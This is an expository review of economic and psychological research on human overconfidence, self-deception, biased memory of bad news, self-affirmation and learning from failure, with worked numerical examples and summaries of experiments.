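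*Misguided Effort* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could learn nothing about their own ability from the results. Drobner and Orhun (2023) describe the design in *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, a plan for what appears to be the same study, with 2,000 American participants. Participants take a logic quiz and estimate their chance of having finished in the top half of a group of four. Two evaluators then decide whether to pay them. One pays people who finished in the top half, and the other tosses a coin, but participants don't know which is which. Only those who got money from one evaluator and nothing from the other go on to a second job, for which the first evaluator will pay them. They earn 10 cents for each task they complete if that evaluator rewards performance, and nothing otherwise.

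Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that she finished in the top half, and the first evaluator paid her nothing. She should conclude that this evaluator has only a 20 per cent chance of being one who rewards performance, so each task is worth 2 cents to her on average. If her real chance of finishing in the top half was 50 per cent, the right figure was 5 cents, and she will probably do too little work. If the first evaluator had paid her, the same overconfidence would have made her too hopeful, and she would probably have done too much.

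In one experiment, both overconfident and underconfident people misjudged the returns on their effort, which led them to choose the wrong amount of effort. According to a summary by FernUni, a Swiss university, overconfident people who did badly at first blamed low returns on effort and worked less, while underconfident people made the opposite mistake. This is good evidence that a false belief about oneself can distort one's beliefs about the world, and through them one's conduct. It doesn't show how long such a mistake lasts when later results could expose it.

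### If the belief about oneself can change

In the model, a person's opinion of herself never changes, but in the experiments it often did. The overconfident men in Bonn overrated their rank by an average of 29 percentage points before the guessing task and 17 afterwards, though nearly four in five still overrated themselves. When Götte and Kozakiewicz allowed for these changes from round to round, the model's predictions came much closer to the men's later guesses. In Özyılmaz's experiment, 22 per cent of the overconfident participants gave some probability to their true rank by the end.

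Heidhues and colleagues intended the assumption as a simplification. They show that the same result follows if a person starts with no fixed opinion of his ability but overestimates his share of any joint work. (When researchers ask married couples how much of the housework each does, the answers usually add up to more than 100 per cent.) He gradually comes to overrate his ability, and then misjudges his circumstances as the manager does. The model therefore requires a bias that more evidence won't remove, but that bias needn't be a fixed opinion of one's own ability.

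*Learning with Misspecified Models* (Galindo, 2023) describes an experiment that compared several theories. A bias in updating explained most people's behaviour better than a fixed belief did. These people took good results as a sign of ability and blamed bad ones on circumstances. A smaller group behaved more as if they had a fixed belief, or one they would abandon only for a clearly better explanation. Very few followed Bayes' rule throughout.

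Blaming circumstances isn't always a sign of bias, however. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) shows that someone who starts with too high an opinion of herself will seem to make excuses even if she reasons perfectly from there. Suppose Ellen is 90 per cent sure that she is good at biology and thinks her exams are equally likely to be fair or unfair. A good student passes a fair exam 90 per cent of the time and an unfair one 30 per cent of the time. For a weak student, the figures are 30 and 10 per cent. If Ellen fails, then by Bayes' rule she should raise the chance that the exam was unfair from 50 to 82 per cent, and lower her confidence in herself only from 90 to 82 per cent. A classmate who was just 10 per cent sure of being good should put the chance of an unfair exam at 58 per cent. Ellen's original confidence may well have come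 from wishful thinking, but her teacher couldn't tell from her complaints alone whether she was also twisting the evidence.

In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, people can doubt their own ability and change their surroundings. An overconfident person is too easily dissatisfied with her surroundings, so she keeps changing them until she has failed in too many places to blame them all. For example, a salesman would close 50 per cent of his sales at an average firm, 30 per cent at a bad one and 70 per cent at a good one, but he is fairly sure that he would close 70 per cent at an average firm and 50 per cent at a bad one. At an average firm he closes 50 per cent, decides that the firm is bad and leaves. Eventually he joins a firm that really is bad and closes only 30 per cent. If he were as good as he thought, he would do better than that at any firm, so he has to lower his opinion of himself.

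Now suppose he underrates himself, and thinks he would close 30 per cent at an average firm and 50 per cent at a good one. At an average firm he closes half, concludes that he has found one of the best firms, and may stay for the rest of his career, never learning that he could have closed 70 per cent elsewhere. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq therefore conclude, contrary to Heidhues and colleagues, that underconfidence does more lasting harm than overconfidence. The published version, *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), keeps the finding that overconfident people revise their self-confidence as they try new surroundings.

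The two models disagree because the salesman has some doubt about his ability and can easily change firms, whereas the manager has no doubt and stays where she is. Heidhues and colleagues also expect overconfident people to change jobs too often. The manager would leave a job in which she expects −1 for one worth −0.5 to her, even though she could get 0 in her current job by giving her assistant the right amount of freedom. But they think moving may help her stay overconfident, because each new job gives her new circumstances to blame. Moving is more likely to correct her if the jobs are similar enough for her to compare the results. It won't help people who are mistaken about a marriage or a child, because they can't easily replace either with another for comparison.

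The manager may also start to doubt her ability only after her belief has stabilized. By then, her own explanation of her results and the true one predict the same output, so if she keeps treating her assistant as before, she can't learn from anything that happens at work whether her doubt is justified.

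## Whether repeated feedback wears a protected belief away

Ellen failed every biology quiz, so discounting her failures at a fixed rate could only delay her learning the truth. But someone who gets both good and bad results can stay wrong forever if she discounts the bad ones heavily enough.

### How much weight failures need

Suppose a teacher is proud of a method she invented for teaching fractions, but the method is unsound. She tests each class at the end of the course. A class has an 80 per cent chance of passing if the method is sound and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. She counts every pass in full, but gives each failure only a fraction, w, of the weight it deserves. Giving good news about oneself more weight than equally informative bad news is called asymmetric updating.

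A pass is twice as likely if the method is sound, so each pass doubles the odds she gives it. A failure is three times as likely if the method is unsound (60 per cent against 20), so each failure should divide her odds by 3. She divides them by only 3 to the power w. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see where a long run of results will take her:

- A pass adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the logarithm of her odds.
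- A failure subtracts w × ln 3, about 1.10w.
- On average 4 classes in 10 pass, so the average change per class is 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 1.10w, or about 0.28 − 0.66w.

The average change is zero when w is about 0.42. Above that, her belief drifts towards the truth. Below it, more evidence makes her surer of a falsehood, even though most of her classes fail. In the table, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her method, and exactly 4 classes in 10 pass.

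| Weight she gives failures | Her odds after 10 classes | Her odds after 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 5 to 1 against | Overwhelmingly against |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 in favour | 21 to 1 against |
| 0.3 | 20 to 1 in favour | More than 25,000 to 1 in favour |

The threshold depends on how easy the test is. If only 10 per cent of classes passed under an unsound method, she would correct herself as long as she gave failures more than 0.15 of their proper weight. If 70 per cent passed, she would have to give failures more than 0.77 of their proper weight. A teacher who sets easy tests can therefore keep a false belief with only a mild bias.

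Forgetting has the same effect if she treats what she remembers as the full record. If she remembers every pass but forgets six in ten failures, she ends up with roughly the same belief as if she remembered everything and gave each failure a weight of 0.4.

### Whether people discount bad news

Economists have looked for asymmetric updating by giving people news about how they did on a test and measuring how much it changes their opinion of themselves. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2019) reviews the results, which conflict. Eil and Rao found in 2011 that people gave good news more weight than bad. Möbius and colleagues found the same, and also that people reacted too little to news of either kind. Later experiments by Coutts, by Barron, and by Schwardmann and van der Weele found weaker signs of the asymmetry or none.

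If the teacher gave passes and failures the same reduced weight, her belief would still move towards the truth, only more slowly. A slight asymmetry wouldn't keep her wrong either, since she recovers even if she gives failures half their weight. So finding some asymmetry in an experiment doesn't show that people can't correct themselves.

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers test for the bias. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* points out that many studies compare news about something people care about with news about something neutral. People may start with different opinions on the two subjects, or hold one opinion more vaguely than the other. They could then react differently to the two kinds of news without any wish to flatter themselves.

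Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, suggests that how people respond to feedback depends on whether they expect to learn the truth. In his experiment, people who didn't expect to learn it gave good news more weight than bad, while those who expected to learn it immediately weighed both equally. This makes sense if people protect beliefs for the comfort they give, because a belief that is about to be disproved gives little comfort. How much participants said the experiment's test mattered to them also depended on whether their news was good or bad.

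A delay may be enough to bring the bias back. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025) gave people partial information about their rank on an intelligence test and told them their true rank four weeks later. They gave less weight to unfavourable information than to favourable. If Drobner is right, people should find it easiest to protect beliefs they never expect to see settled, such as the belief that they are kind.

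### What people remember a month later

Zimmermann's own experiment suggests that bad news may change people's beliefs at first but lose its effect later. Students in Bonn solved ten puzzles from an intelligence test and estimated their chance of being in the top half of a group of ten. He then told each student whether they had ranked above or below each of three other group members, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, two equally able students could get different news. Some students gave a second estimate the same day and others a month later.

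| News | Average change the same day | Average change a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Good (ranked above at least two of the three) | Up 11 points | Up 11 points |
| Bad (ranked above one or none) | Down 14 points | Down 4 points |

The students understood the bad news and didn't resist it on the first day. But a month later it had lost almost three-quarters of its effect, while good news had lost none.

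A month after the news, Zimmermann asked another group how many of the three people they had beaten, and paid 2 euros for a correct answer. Of those who had received good news, 91 per cent answered correctly, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received bad news. All but one person in this group had remembered the news twenty minutes after hearing it. The people who had heard bad news tended to misremember it as better than it was. They also recalled less about the parts of the session that involved the intelligence test, but recalled the other parts as well as everyone else did.

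A quarter of the people who had received bad news said they couldn't recall it, compared with about 4 per cent of those who had received good news. Saying this earned them nothing, while a guess might have earned 2 euros, and Zimmermann suspected that they were avoiding the memory. In a separate task, he asked 45 people which of four numbers they had seen on a list. Many of them didn't know, but only one declined to guess. When he offered another group much more money for recalling their news correctly, they did better, so it seems that people often still had the memory.

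People could learn from these gaps in their memory, as Bénabou and Tirole's writer does when she remembers no harsh reviews. Someone who was equally likely to have had good or bad news, and can't recall which, should put the chance that it was bad at about 87 per cent. The students in Bonn mostly didn't reason like this, or their confidence would not have recovered as it did.

It is harder to say whether such people would ever correct themselves. If the teacher kept only 27 per cent of the effect of each failure, as the students' estimates suggest, she would be well below the threshold of 42 per cent and would grow surer of her method. But if she forgot results at the rates in the recall test, each failure would count for about 55 per cent as much as a pass of equal strength, and she would slowly learn the truth. Both comparisons are rough, because Zimmermann gave people news only once, and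 someone who hears the same bad news every month has less time to forget it.

An announcement prevented most of the loss. Zimmermann told 115 people, just after they got their news, that in a month they would have to estimate their rank and that their pay would depend on accuracy. When they came back, bad news still lowered their estimates by about 16 points. Cordes and colleagues' participants also got the truth after a month, yet they discounted bad news. Perhaps the results differed because Zimmermann's participants knew they would have to work out the answer themselves, which gave them a reason to rehearse the news or write it down.

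### Answer keys

In 2011 Zoë Chance and colleagues introduced a way to give people a flattering belief and then track it. They let some people take a test with the answers printed on the page. These people scored well and predicted they would also do well on a second test without the answers. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* reports that in one version, people could earn up to $20 depending on their second score and how accurately they predicted it. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their second scores, and Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015) reports that they earned 20 per cent less than the others.

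Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, asked how long the inflated predictions last. In their first experiment, 71 people took four general-knowledge tests of ten questions each and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. About half of them found an answer key under the first test, with a note that they could check their answers but should do their own work. This group reported an average of 7.9 correct answers, against 4.5 for the others, so evidently many of them had used the key. Before each later test, participants looked through the questions, which let them see that there was no key, and predicted their score. They marked their own answers afterwards.

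In a second experiment with 148 people, the first and third tests came with an answer key. The table gives the average prediction minus the average score. A negative figure means people scored higher than they had predicted.

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, key for Test 1 | +1.34 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| First experiment, no key | +0.46 | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| Second experiment, keys for Tests 1 and 3 | +0.51 | −0.51 (had the key) | +0.47 |
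| Second experiment, no key | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

In the first experiment, the overestimate shrank after each honest result, and by Test 4 it was no longer statistically significant. Chance and colleagues conclude that two honest results were enough to end the self-deception, and that a second chance to cheat revived it.

The evidence for decay is better than the evidence for revival. The overestimate described as gone (0.42) is almost as large as the one described as revived (0.47), and the second is significant partly because it comes from 80 people rather than 36. Compared with people who never had a key, the overestimate on Test 4 was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second, which suggests that the second key had some effect. But nobody in the second experiment had a key only once, so this comparison has to be made across two experiments. Everyone who had a key for Test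 1 also had one for Test 3, so their third test could not show whether their overconfidence had faded by then.

It is also unclear how much of the overestimate was self-deception. A question looks easier when the answer is printed below it, so an honest person could think she would have known most of the answers. In the first experiment, however, the overestimate came mainly from people whose questionnaire answers showed a general tendency to flatter themselves. They overestimated their second score by 1.74, while the others who had an answer key showed no significant overestimate on any test. This suggests that the overestimate was motivated, though each half had only about 18 people.

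Another reason to want independent evidence is that Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, has alleged fraud in papers by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote both answer-key papers. Gino maintains her innocence, according to *Inside an Academic Scandal*. Her collaborators report on the website Many Co-Authors that she was involved in collecting data for three of the four studies in the 2011 paper and for neither of the 2015 experiments.

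Other researchers have also found that people who see hints or answers on one test expect to do better on the next than people who don't. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, asked 47 students in China to judge which half of a picture contained more dots. Those who had seen hints on a first test predicted about 34 correct answers out of 50 on the next, compared with 27 for the others, but both groups got about 20. *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Sara Loughran Dommer gave 204 people in America an intelligence test, and that those who could see the answers expected to do better on a later test without them.

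The decay has weaker independent support. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) had 64 students take four dot tests without feedback and then four more with it. After the second and third of the later tests, they told students that their score was below average. Students who had seen the answers to the first test overestimated their fourth score by 2.9 out of 20 without feedback and by only 0.7 with it. But students who had never seen answers improved just as much, from 3.0 to almost zero, so the feedback seems to have reduced ordinary overconfidence as well. Practice may also have helped, because everyone did the tests with feedback second, and their predictions for Test 2 were already lower in that round, before they had received any feedback.

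### Years of public results

If two honest tests can correct a false belief in a laboratory, years of public results should remove most of it. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries, with an average of nearly 19 years' experience. Each had an Elo rating, which rises with wins, falls with losses, and predicts how a player will do against any other rated player.

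On average, the players said their true ability was 89 points above their rating. A player 89 points stronger than her opponent would expect to score about 63 per cent against her, so the players in effect thought they would usually beat people exactly as good as themselves. About 60 per cent said their rating was too low, four times as many as said it was too high, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

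Some of these players might have been right, because a rating lags behind a player who is improving quickly. A talented teenager could easily be 89 points better than her rating. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed.

These results show that some overconfidence survives a great deal of accurate feedback. They don't rule out that feedback reduces it, because the survey had no comparable group of players without ratings, who might have overrated themselves by 300 points. The players may also have been overconfident by 89 points while being realistic about much larger differences. For example, someone who thinks she is slightly better than her rating will still expect to lose to a grandmaster.

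Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 managers who had more money at stake. Each ran a shop in a chain selling food and drink. Every quarter the company ranked them, mainly on profits, sales growth and service, and sent each manager a table of everyone's results. Their bonuses depended on these results, and the median bonus was about 22 per cent of base salary.

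Huffman and colleagues asked the managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in, then compared the answers with a statistical forecast based on each manager's past results. By that standard, 48 per cent of the managers were overconfident and 21 per cent were underconfident. Managers with long experience were about as overconfident as the rest, though they had seen many more rankings.

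The managers also had to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, about two months after learning it. Those who had finished at the very top remembered it accurately, but the others made many mistakes, mostly in their own favour. If poor memory were the only cause, the top managers should have made mistakes too. Those who misremembered in their own favour were also especially likely to predict too high a rank.

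This fits the idea that people stay overconfident by forgetting bad results, but it doesn't show whether the overconfidence or the flattering memory came first. A manager may predict too much because she remembers her past results as better than they were. Or she may think highly of herself for some other reason and fill the gaps in her memory with the results she would expect. Zimmermann's experiment is stronger evidence because he randomly chose who got bad news.

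The overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, but they hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment on delegation, gave employees less freedom, much as Heidhues and colleagues' model of misguided learning would predict. Confidence may have made them work harder, making up for any harm. The managers whose overconfidence hurt them most may also have left the company. With only 230 managers, Huffman and colleagues could have missed a modest difference, and they describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. Still, if overconfidence had led these managers to make damaging mistakes for years, their rankings would probably show some sign of it.

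### When apparent overconfidence is reasonable

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra have objected that people can look overconfident as a group while each of them reasons correctly. Suppose a company hires 100 managers, half of them good and half bad. A bad manager has a disastrous year 40 per cent of the time, and a good one never does. After a year, 50 good managers and 30 bad ones have avoided disaster. Each of these 80 should put her chance of being good at 62.5 per cent. So 80 per cent of the managers reasonably think they are probably in the better half.

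A survey that found this would not have found any bias. But in this example, the managers soon stop looking overconfident as they gain experience. After five years, only about 4 of the 50 bad managers will have escaped disaster, and about 54 managers in all will think they are good. The managers in Huffman and colleagues' study didn't become more realistic with experience in this way.

Those managers might also have known something that the rankings didn't show, such as that a difficult employee was about to leave. Huffman and colleagues tested this with a model of managers who reason perfectly and have private information, choosing whatever form of that information best fitted the managers' actual predictions. The model still fitted very poorly, and the private information it required was implausible. A model in which managers remembered their past results too favourably fitted much better.

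Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005) explain in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* how most people can rate themselves above average without being mistaken. People disagree about what makes a good driver, and they practise what they think matters. Suppose Ann cares three times as much about parking as about driving on snow, and Bill cares three times as much about snow. Each has ten hours to practise, and skill in each task equals the square root of the hours spent on it. To become the best driver by her own standard, Ann spends nine hours on parking and one on snow, while Bill does the reverse. By Ann's standard, she scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and Bill scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. By Bill's standard, the scores are reversed, so each correctly thinks they are the better driver.

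Elga considered a simpler form of this excuse for his own high opinion of himself. Santos-Pinto and Sobel add that people choose what to get good at, so even those who start with equal talent will come to think well of themselves. In their model, the effect is larger when an ability involves more skills and when people disagree more about how important each skill is. It should therefore be large for driving or parenting.

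Neither Ann nor Bill has an error to correct until circumstances change. If Ann moves somewhere with heavy snow and keeps judging herself by her parking, she will start to overlook a real weakness. But this explanation doesn't help much with the chess players or shop managers, because each group has a single published ranking and the researchers asked people about that ranking.

### Overconfidence without a motive

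A person may also overrate herself because she lacks the skill to see her mistakes. The psychologist David Dunning gives this explanation for patterns like the one in Heck and colleagues' survey, where the weakest players overestimated themselves most and the strongest were about right. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Dunning and Carmen Sanchez in which complete beginners were not overconfident but became so after a little learning. Sanchez thinks doctors straight out of medical school may be fairly safe, because they ask someone when they don't know.

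*Unskilled and optimistic* cites earlier research in which chess and poker players predicted their results before a tournament. They too expected to do better than they did, and the weaker players overestimated by more, although they knew how good they were. A chess player can learn how strong she is from her rating, even if she doesn't understand her blunders. Weak players surely miss many of their own blunders, and lack of skill may explain that, but it doesn't easily explain why they think the next game will go better.

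Zimmermann's experiment distinguishes motive from lack of skill more clearly. He compared people with the same rank who had received different news by chance, so a difference in ability can't explain why those with bad news forgot more of it. Telling people in advance that they would be paid for accuracy also helped them remember the bad news, though it couldn't have changed their intelligence.

Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, describe a third source of overconfidence, which requires neither a motive nor a lack of skill. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. If they judge themselves by counting profitable and unprofitable sales, they will overestimate their ability. Among customers of a Dutch bank, those who had sold at a gain more often rated their own performance more highly, even after the researchers controlled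 for their actual performance.

In an experiment, a computer sold a randomly chosen winning share for some participants and a randomly chosen losing share for others. Everyone could see the gains and losses on the shares they still held. The two groups had picked almost the same number of good shares, 5.80 and 5.76 on average, and had made similar profits. But participants whose winners the computer had sold were more confident that they would beat other people next time. In a second experiment, participants whose winners had been sold went on to buy more risky shares, and more often bought too many.

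Gödker and colleagues argue that these investors may weigh good and bad news evenly and go wrong only because they leave out losses on shares they haven't sold. If so, hearing more about their completed sales would make them more overconfident. They would need a record that includes the shares they still hold, and if leaving those out was their only mistake, they would have no particular reason to reject it.

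## Whether feeling secure about oneself makes errors easier to admit

Zimmermann's students seem to have forgotten bad news about their intelligence partly because it was unpleasant to remember. They might have remembered it if they had already felt more secure about themselves. Research on this kind of security gives the best empirical reason to think that a favourable view of themselves can help people correct their mistakes.

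### Self-affirmation

The social psychologist Claude Steele proposed in *The Psychology of Self-Affirmation* (1988) that people want above all to see themselves as good and capable on the whole, so they can tolerate being bad at some things. A smoker who reads that cigarettes may kill him feels foolish. He can feel better by finding fault with the research, or by thinking about what a devoted father he is. If he thinks about being a good father, he has less reason to attack the research, even though he has learned nothing new about cigarettes.

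Psychologists test the theory with an exercise called self-affirmation, in which people write for a few minutes about a value important to them before receiving bad news. People usually write about something unrelated to the news, which makes the exercise different from repeating a reassurance such as "I am an excellent driver."

Legault, Al-Khindi and Inzlicht (2012), in *Preserving Integrity in the Face of Performance Threat*, looked at how a self-affirmation exercise affected people's responses to their own mistakes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Affirmation Enhances Performance, Makes Us Receptive to Our Mistakes*, thirty-eight undergraduates ranked six kinds of value, such as religious, political and aesthetic ones. Some then spent five minutes writing about why their top value was important to them, while the others wrote about why theirs was not very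 important. All of them then had to press a button whenever the letter M appeared on a screen, but not when a W appeared. If they made a mistake, the screen showed the word "Wrong!"

According to Mindful's *How the Brain Changes When We Practice Knowing Our Minds*, the affirmed students mistakenly pressed the button for 7 per cent of the Ws, compared with 12.4 per cent for the other group. They also had a stronger error-related negativity, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that begins within a tenth of a second of a mistake. After correct answers, the two groups' brain activity was similar. Among the affirmed students, the strength of the error signal was more closely related to the number of mistakes than in the other group. Legault and colleagues suggest that the affirmed students were more receptive to their errors and so corrected them better.

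However, no group wrote about something neutral. Arguing that the thing you care about most doesn't matter could be unsettling, so the exercise may have made the second group worse instead of making the first group better. Also, pressing a button for a W is only a slip, so students who saw the word "Wrong!" had nothing to dispute and no belief about themselves to revise.

### What the brain's response to a mistake shows

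Researchers disagree about what produces the signal. One theory is that it reflects a conflict between the response a person has just made and the correct one, which her brain is still preparing. Another is that it is a learning signal that arises when things go worse than expected and trains her to act differently. Both theories imply a link between the signal and correction, and there does seem to be one. Themanson, Rosen and colleagues (2012), in *Alterations in error-related brain activity and post-error behavior over time*, gave 61 students the same task twice, about two days apart. Students whose signal strengthened more between the sessions improved more at answering correctly straight after a mistake.

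But a person can have the signal without noticing her mistake. In some experiments, people have to look away from a target that suddenly appears, and they sometimes glance at it first without realising. *Error awareness and the insula* explains that early studies found the signal on both noticed and unnoticed errors, while a later wave, the error positivity, appeared only when people knew they had made a mistake. Some later studies found a weaker signal on errors people were less likely to notice. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, found that people can also notice a mistake without the signal. A stronger signal in the affirmed students therefore doesn't establish that they noticed more of their mistakes.

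The stronger signal doesn't establish that the affirmed students felt calmer about their errors either. Anxious people tend to have a stronger signal, and *Anxiety and error monitoring* argues that people experience errors as threatening. If the signal measures how threatening a mistake feels, the affirmed students felt more threatened than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that affirmation works by making people feel safe. Legault thinks some distress about errors can be good.

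There is also reason to doubt small studies of this signal. In another 2012 experiment, Inzlicht and Al-Khindi gave people a placebo and let some of them think it would make them anxious. Those people, who could blame their nerves on the placebo, had a weaker signal after mistakes, but each group had fewer than 20 people. Cano Rodilla, Beauducel and Leue (2016), in *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors*, repeated the experiment with groups of 48 and 51 and found no difference. Elkins-Brown, Saunders and Inzlicht (2018), in *The misattribution of emotions and the error-related negativity*, tried again, also found no difference, and accepted that the original result may have been a false positive. Their placebo didn't reduce people's anxiety, though, so it wasn't a clean test. Neither replication involved self-affirmation, but Inzlicht and Al-Khindi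 also worked on Legault's study, which came out the same year as their placebo experiment and had groups of about the same size.

### Accepting unwelcome information

Health researchers have tested self-affirmation on many more people, and they measure something closer to admitting a mistake. They typically ask some participants to affirm a value, then warn everyone about something they do, such as smoking. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) combines 144 tests. The effect in the table is the difference between the average affirmed and unaffirmed person, in standard deviations. The last column converts this into the chance that a randomly chosen affirmed person did better than a randomly chosen unaffirmed one, assuming that results in both groups follow a bell curve. This chance would be 50 per cent if affirmation had no effect.

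| What researchers measured | Tests | People | Effect | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 55% |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 59% |

So affirmation does seem to make people a little more willing to accept that they are harming themselves. Oddly, though, it had the largest effect on behaviour. If people changed what they did because they had accepted the warning, one would expect the effect to shrink at each step, since some people accept a warning and do nothing about it. Perhaps affirmation helps people act in some other way, for instance by giving them more self-control. Or the figure for behaviour may be too high, because those studies were smaller, averaging 59 people each, and small studies are more likely to be published if they happen to find a large effect.

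*The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025) combined 129 tests and found that affirmation slightly improved people's view of themselves and their general well-being, and that some of the benefits lasted. This supports Steele's assumption that the exercise makes people feel more secure. The analysis did not examine whether it made them more open to criticism.

Accepting bad news can leave people worse off. Vohs and Park (2013) predicted that affirmed people who fail at something will take the failure seriously, lower their opinion of their ability and give up. Giving up is right if the goal is out of reach. But Bénabou and Tirole's impatient writer, who won't start a book she thinks has only an even chance of success, might have been better off ignoring her harsh review. The threat that affirmation removes can also be useful. Voisin (2018) argues in *When stereotype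 threat does not impair performance, self-affirmation can be harmful* that the exercise can backfire on people who are coping well with the fear of confirming a bad stereotype about their group. Such people may be working harder to prove the stereotype wrong.

### Learning from failure

If threats to self-esteem stop people from learning, people should learn less from being wrong than from being right. The psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach found this pattern in five studies with 1,674 people. In one version of their task, people saw two symbols from an invented script and guessed which one stood for an animal. The researchers told some people that all their guesses were right and others that all their guesses were wrong. Because there were only two symbols, both groups could work out the correct answer. Later, both groups saw the same symbols and were asked to choose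 the one that stood for a non-living object.

*Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports that people learned less after being told they were wrong, even when they could earn money by learning. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where the research was done, people who had been right answered 80 per cent of the later questions about symbols correctly, compared with 59 per cent for people who had been wrong. The school gives scores of 62 and 48 per cent for telemarketers who took a similar quiz about customer service. Since guessing would have given them 50 per cent, the telemarketers who had been wrong apparently learned nothing.

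The difference disappeared when people watched someone else play. They learned as much from that person's wrong guesses as from the right ones. In another study, people who had failed reported lower self-esteem, which statistically accounted for some of the difference in learning. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure hurts people's pride, so they stop paying attention.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* offers a simpler explanation. Someone who has learned nothing may follow the same hunch again on the test, and so answer correctly if her first guess was right and incorrectly if it was wrong. Suppose 39 of every 100 people learn the answer, whether their first guess was right or wrong. Of the other 61, suppose 41 follow their original hunch and 20 go against it. Then 39 + 41 = 80 people answer correctly after success, and 39 + 20 = 59 after failure. These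 match the scores in the symbols experiment, even though both groups in this example learned equally well. The commentary also reports an experiment that produced the same pattern without giving people any feedback to learn from.

This explanation also covers the result about watching other people, because an observer has no guess of her own to repeat. But it doesn't explain the result of a further study described by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022) in *You Think Failure is Hard?* Some people heard that their answers were wrong and others heard nothing. A few minutes later, those told they were wrong remembered fewer of the answers they had given. A habit of sticking to one's first guess wouldn't make people forget what it was. In their reply to the commentary, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach denied that consistency explained their original results, but Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from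 Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, accepts that both consistency and hurt pride are at work in the task.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the same gap in scores, but a change in wording can nearly close it. *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 260 people each. In the first, some people heard that they would get 50 cents for taking part and another 50 cents for each correct answer on the three-question test. In this group, those who had failed learned nothing. Others heard that they had $2 and would lose 50 cents for each wrong answer, which comes to the same pay. In this second group, those who had failed did learn, and scored nearly as well as those who had succeeded. The gap seems to have closed partly because the successful people did worse, since the wording made no significant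 difference to scores overall.

In the second experiment, the gap was smaller when people also saw the correct answer, though this could have been chance. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more experiments with 1,306 people. It found the usual gap whether the feedback referred to "your answer" or "the answer". But when people had to learn a rule and received a short explanation of it after the feedback, those who had failed did as well as the others and sometimes better.

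Part of the difficulty in learning from failure must be working out what the right answer was. A brief explanation is enough to get people's attention back, which would be hard to explain if failure mainly hurt their pride. Fishbach also points out that people learn more by guessing wrongly and then seeing the answer than by reading the question and answer together. They are especially likely to learn from a mistake if they were confident in their answer, perhaps because the mistake surprises them. So confidence alone doesn't make people resist correction.

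### General worth and particular claims

The affirmed students in Legault's study wrote about values such as religion or art, then did a task that required them not to press a button. The writing gave them no reason to think they were good at the task. Favourable beliefs about one's values and about one's skill at a task can both make a person feel secure, but they have opposite effects on correcting errors.

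The teacher who is proud of her unsound method for teaching fractions might feel secure because she believes she is a worthwhile person whatever happens in her classroom. A failed test is no evidence against that belief, so she can look at the results without having to explain them away. If she instead feels secure because she believes her method works, every failed class is evidence against that belief, and she can keep it only by discounting her failures.

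The experiments on self-affirmation support only the first kind of security. A person can feel that her life has worth without deceiving herself, because there is hardly anything in that feeling for evidence to contradict. If Steele is right, people protect beliefs like the teacher's because they think their worth depends on those beliefs, and affirmation gives them less reason to protect them. The research is therefore an argument against a protective policy, even though it also supports thinking well of oneself.

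Many beliefs fall somewhere between the two. The belief "I am a good teacher" can survive one failed class, and probably should, but it shouldn't survive ten years of them. Taylor and Brown thought people often admit a particular weakness while keeping a high opinion of themselves in general. A teacher could admit every failure in this way, and sincerely try to fix each one, without ever considering whether together they show poor teaching.

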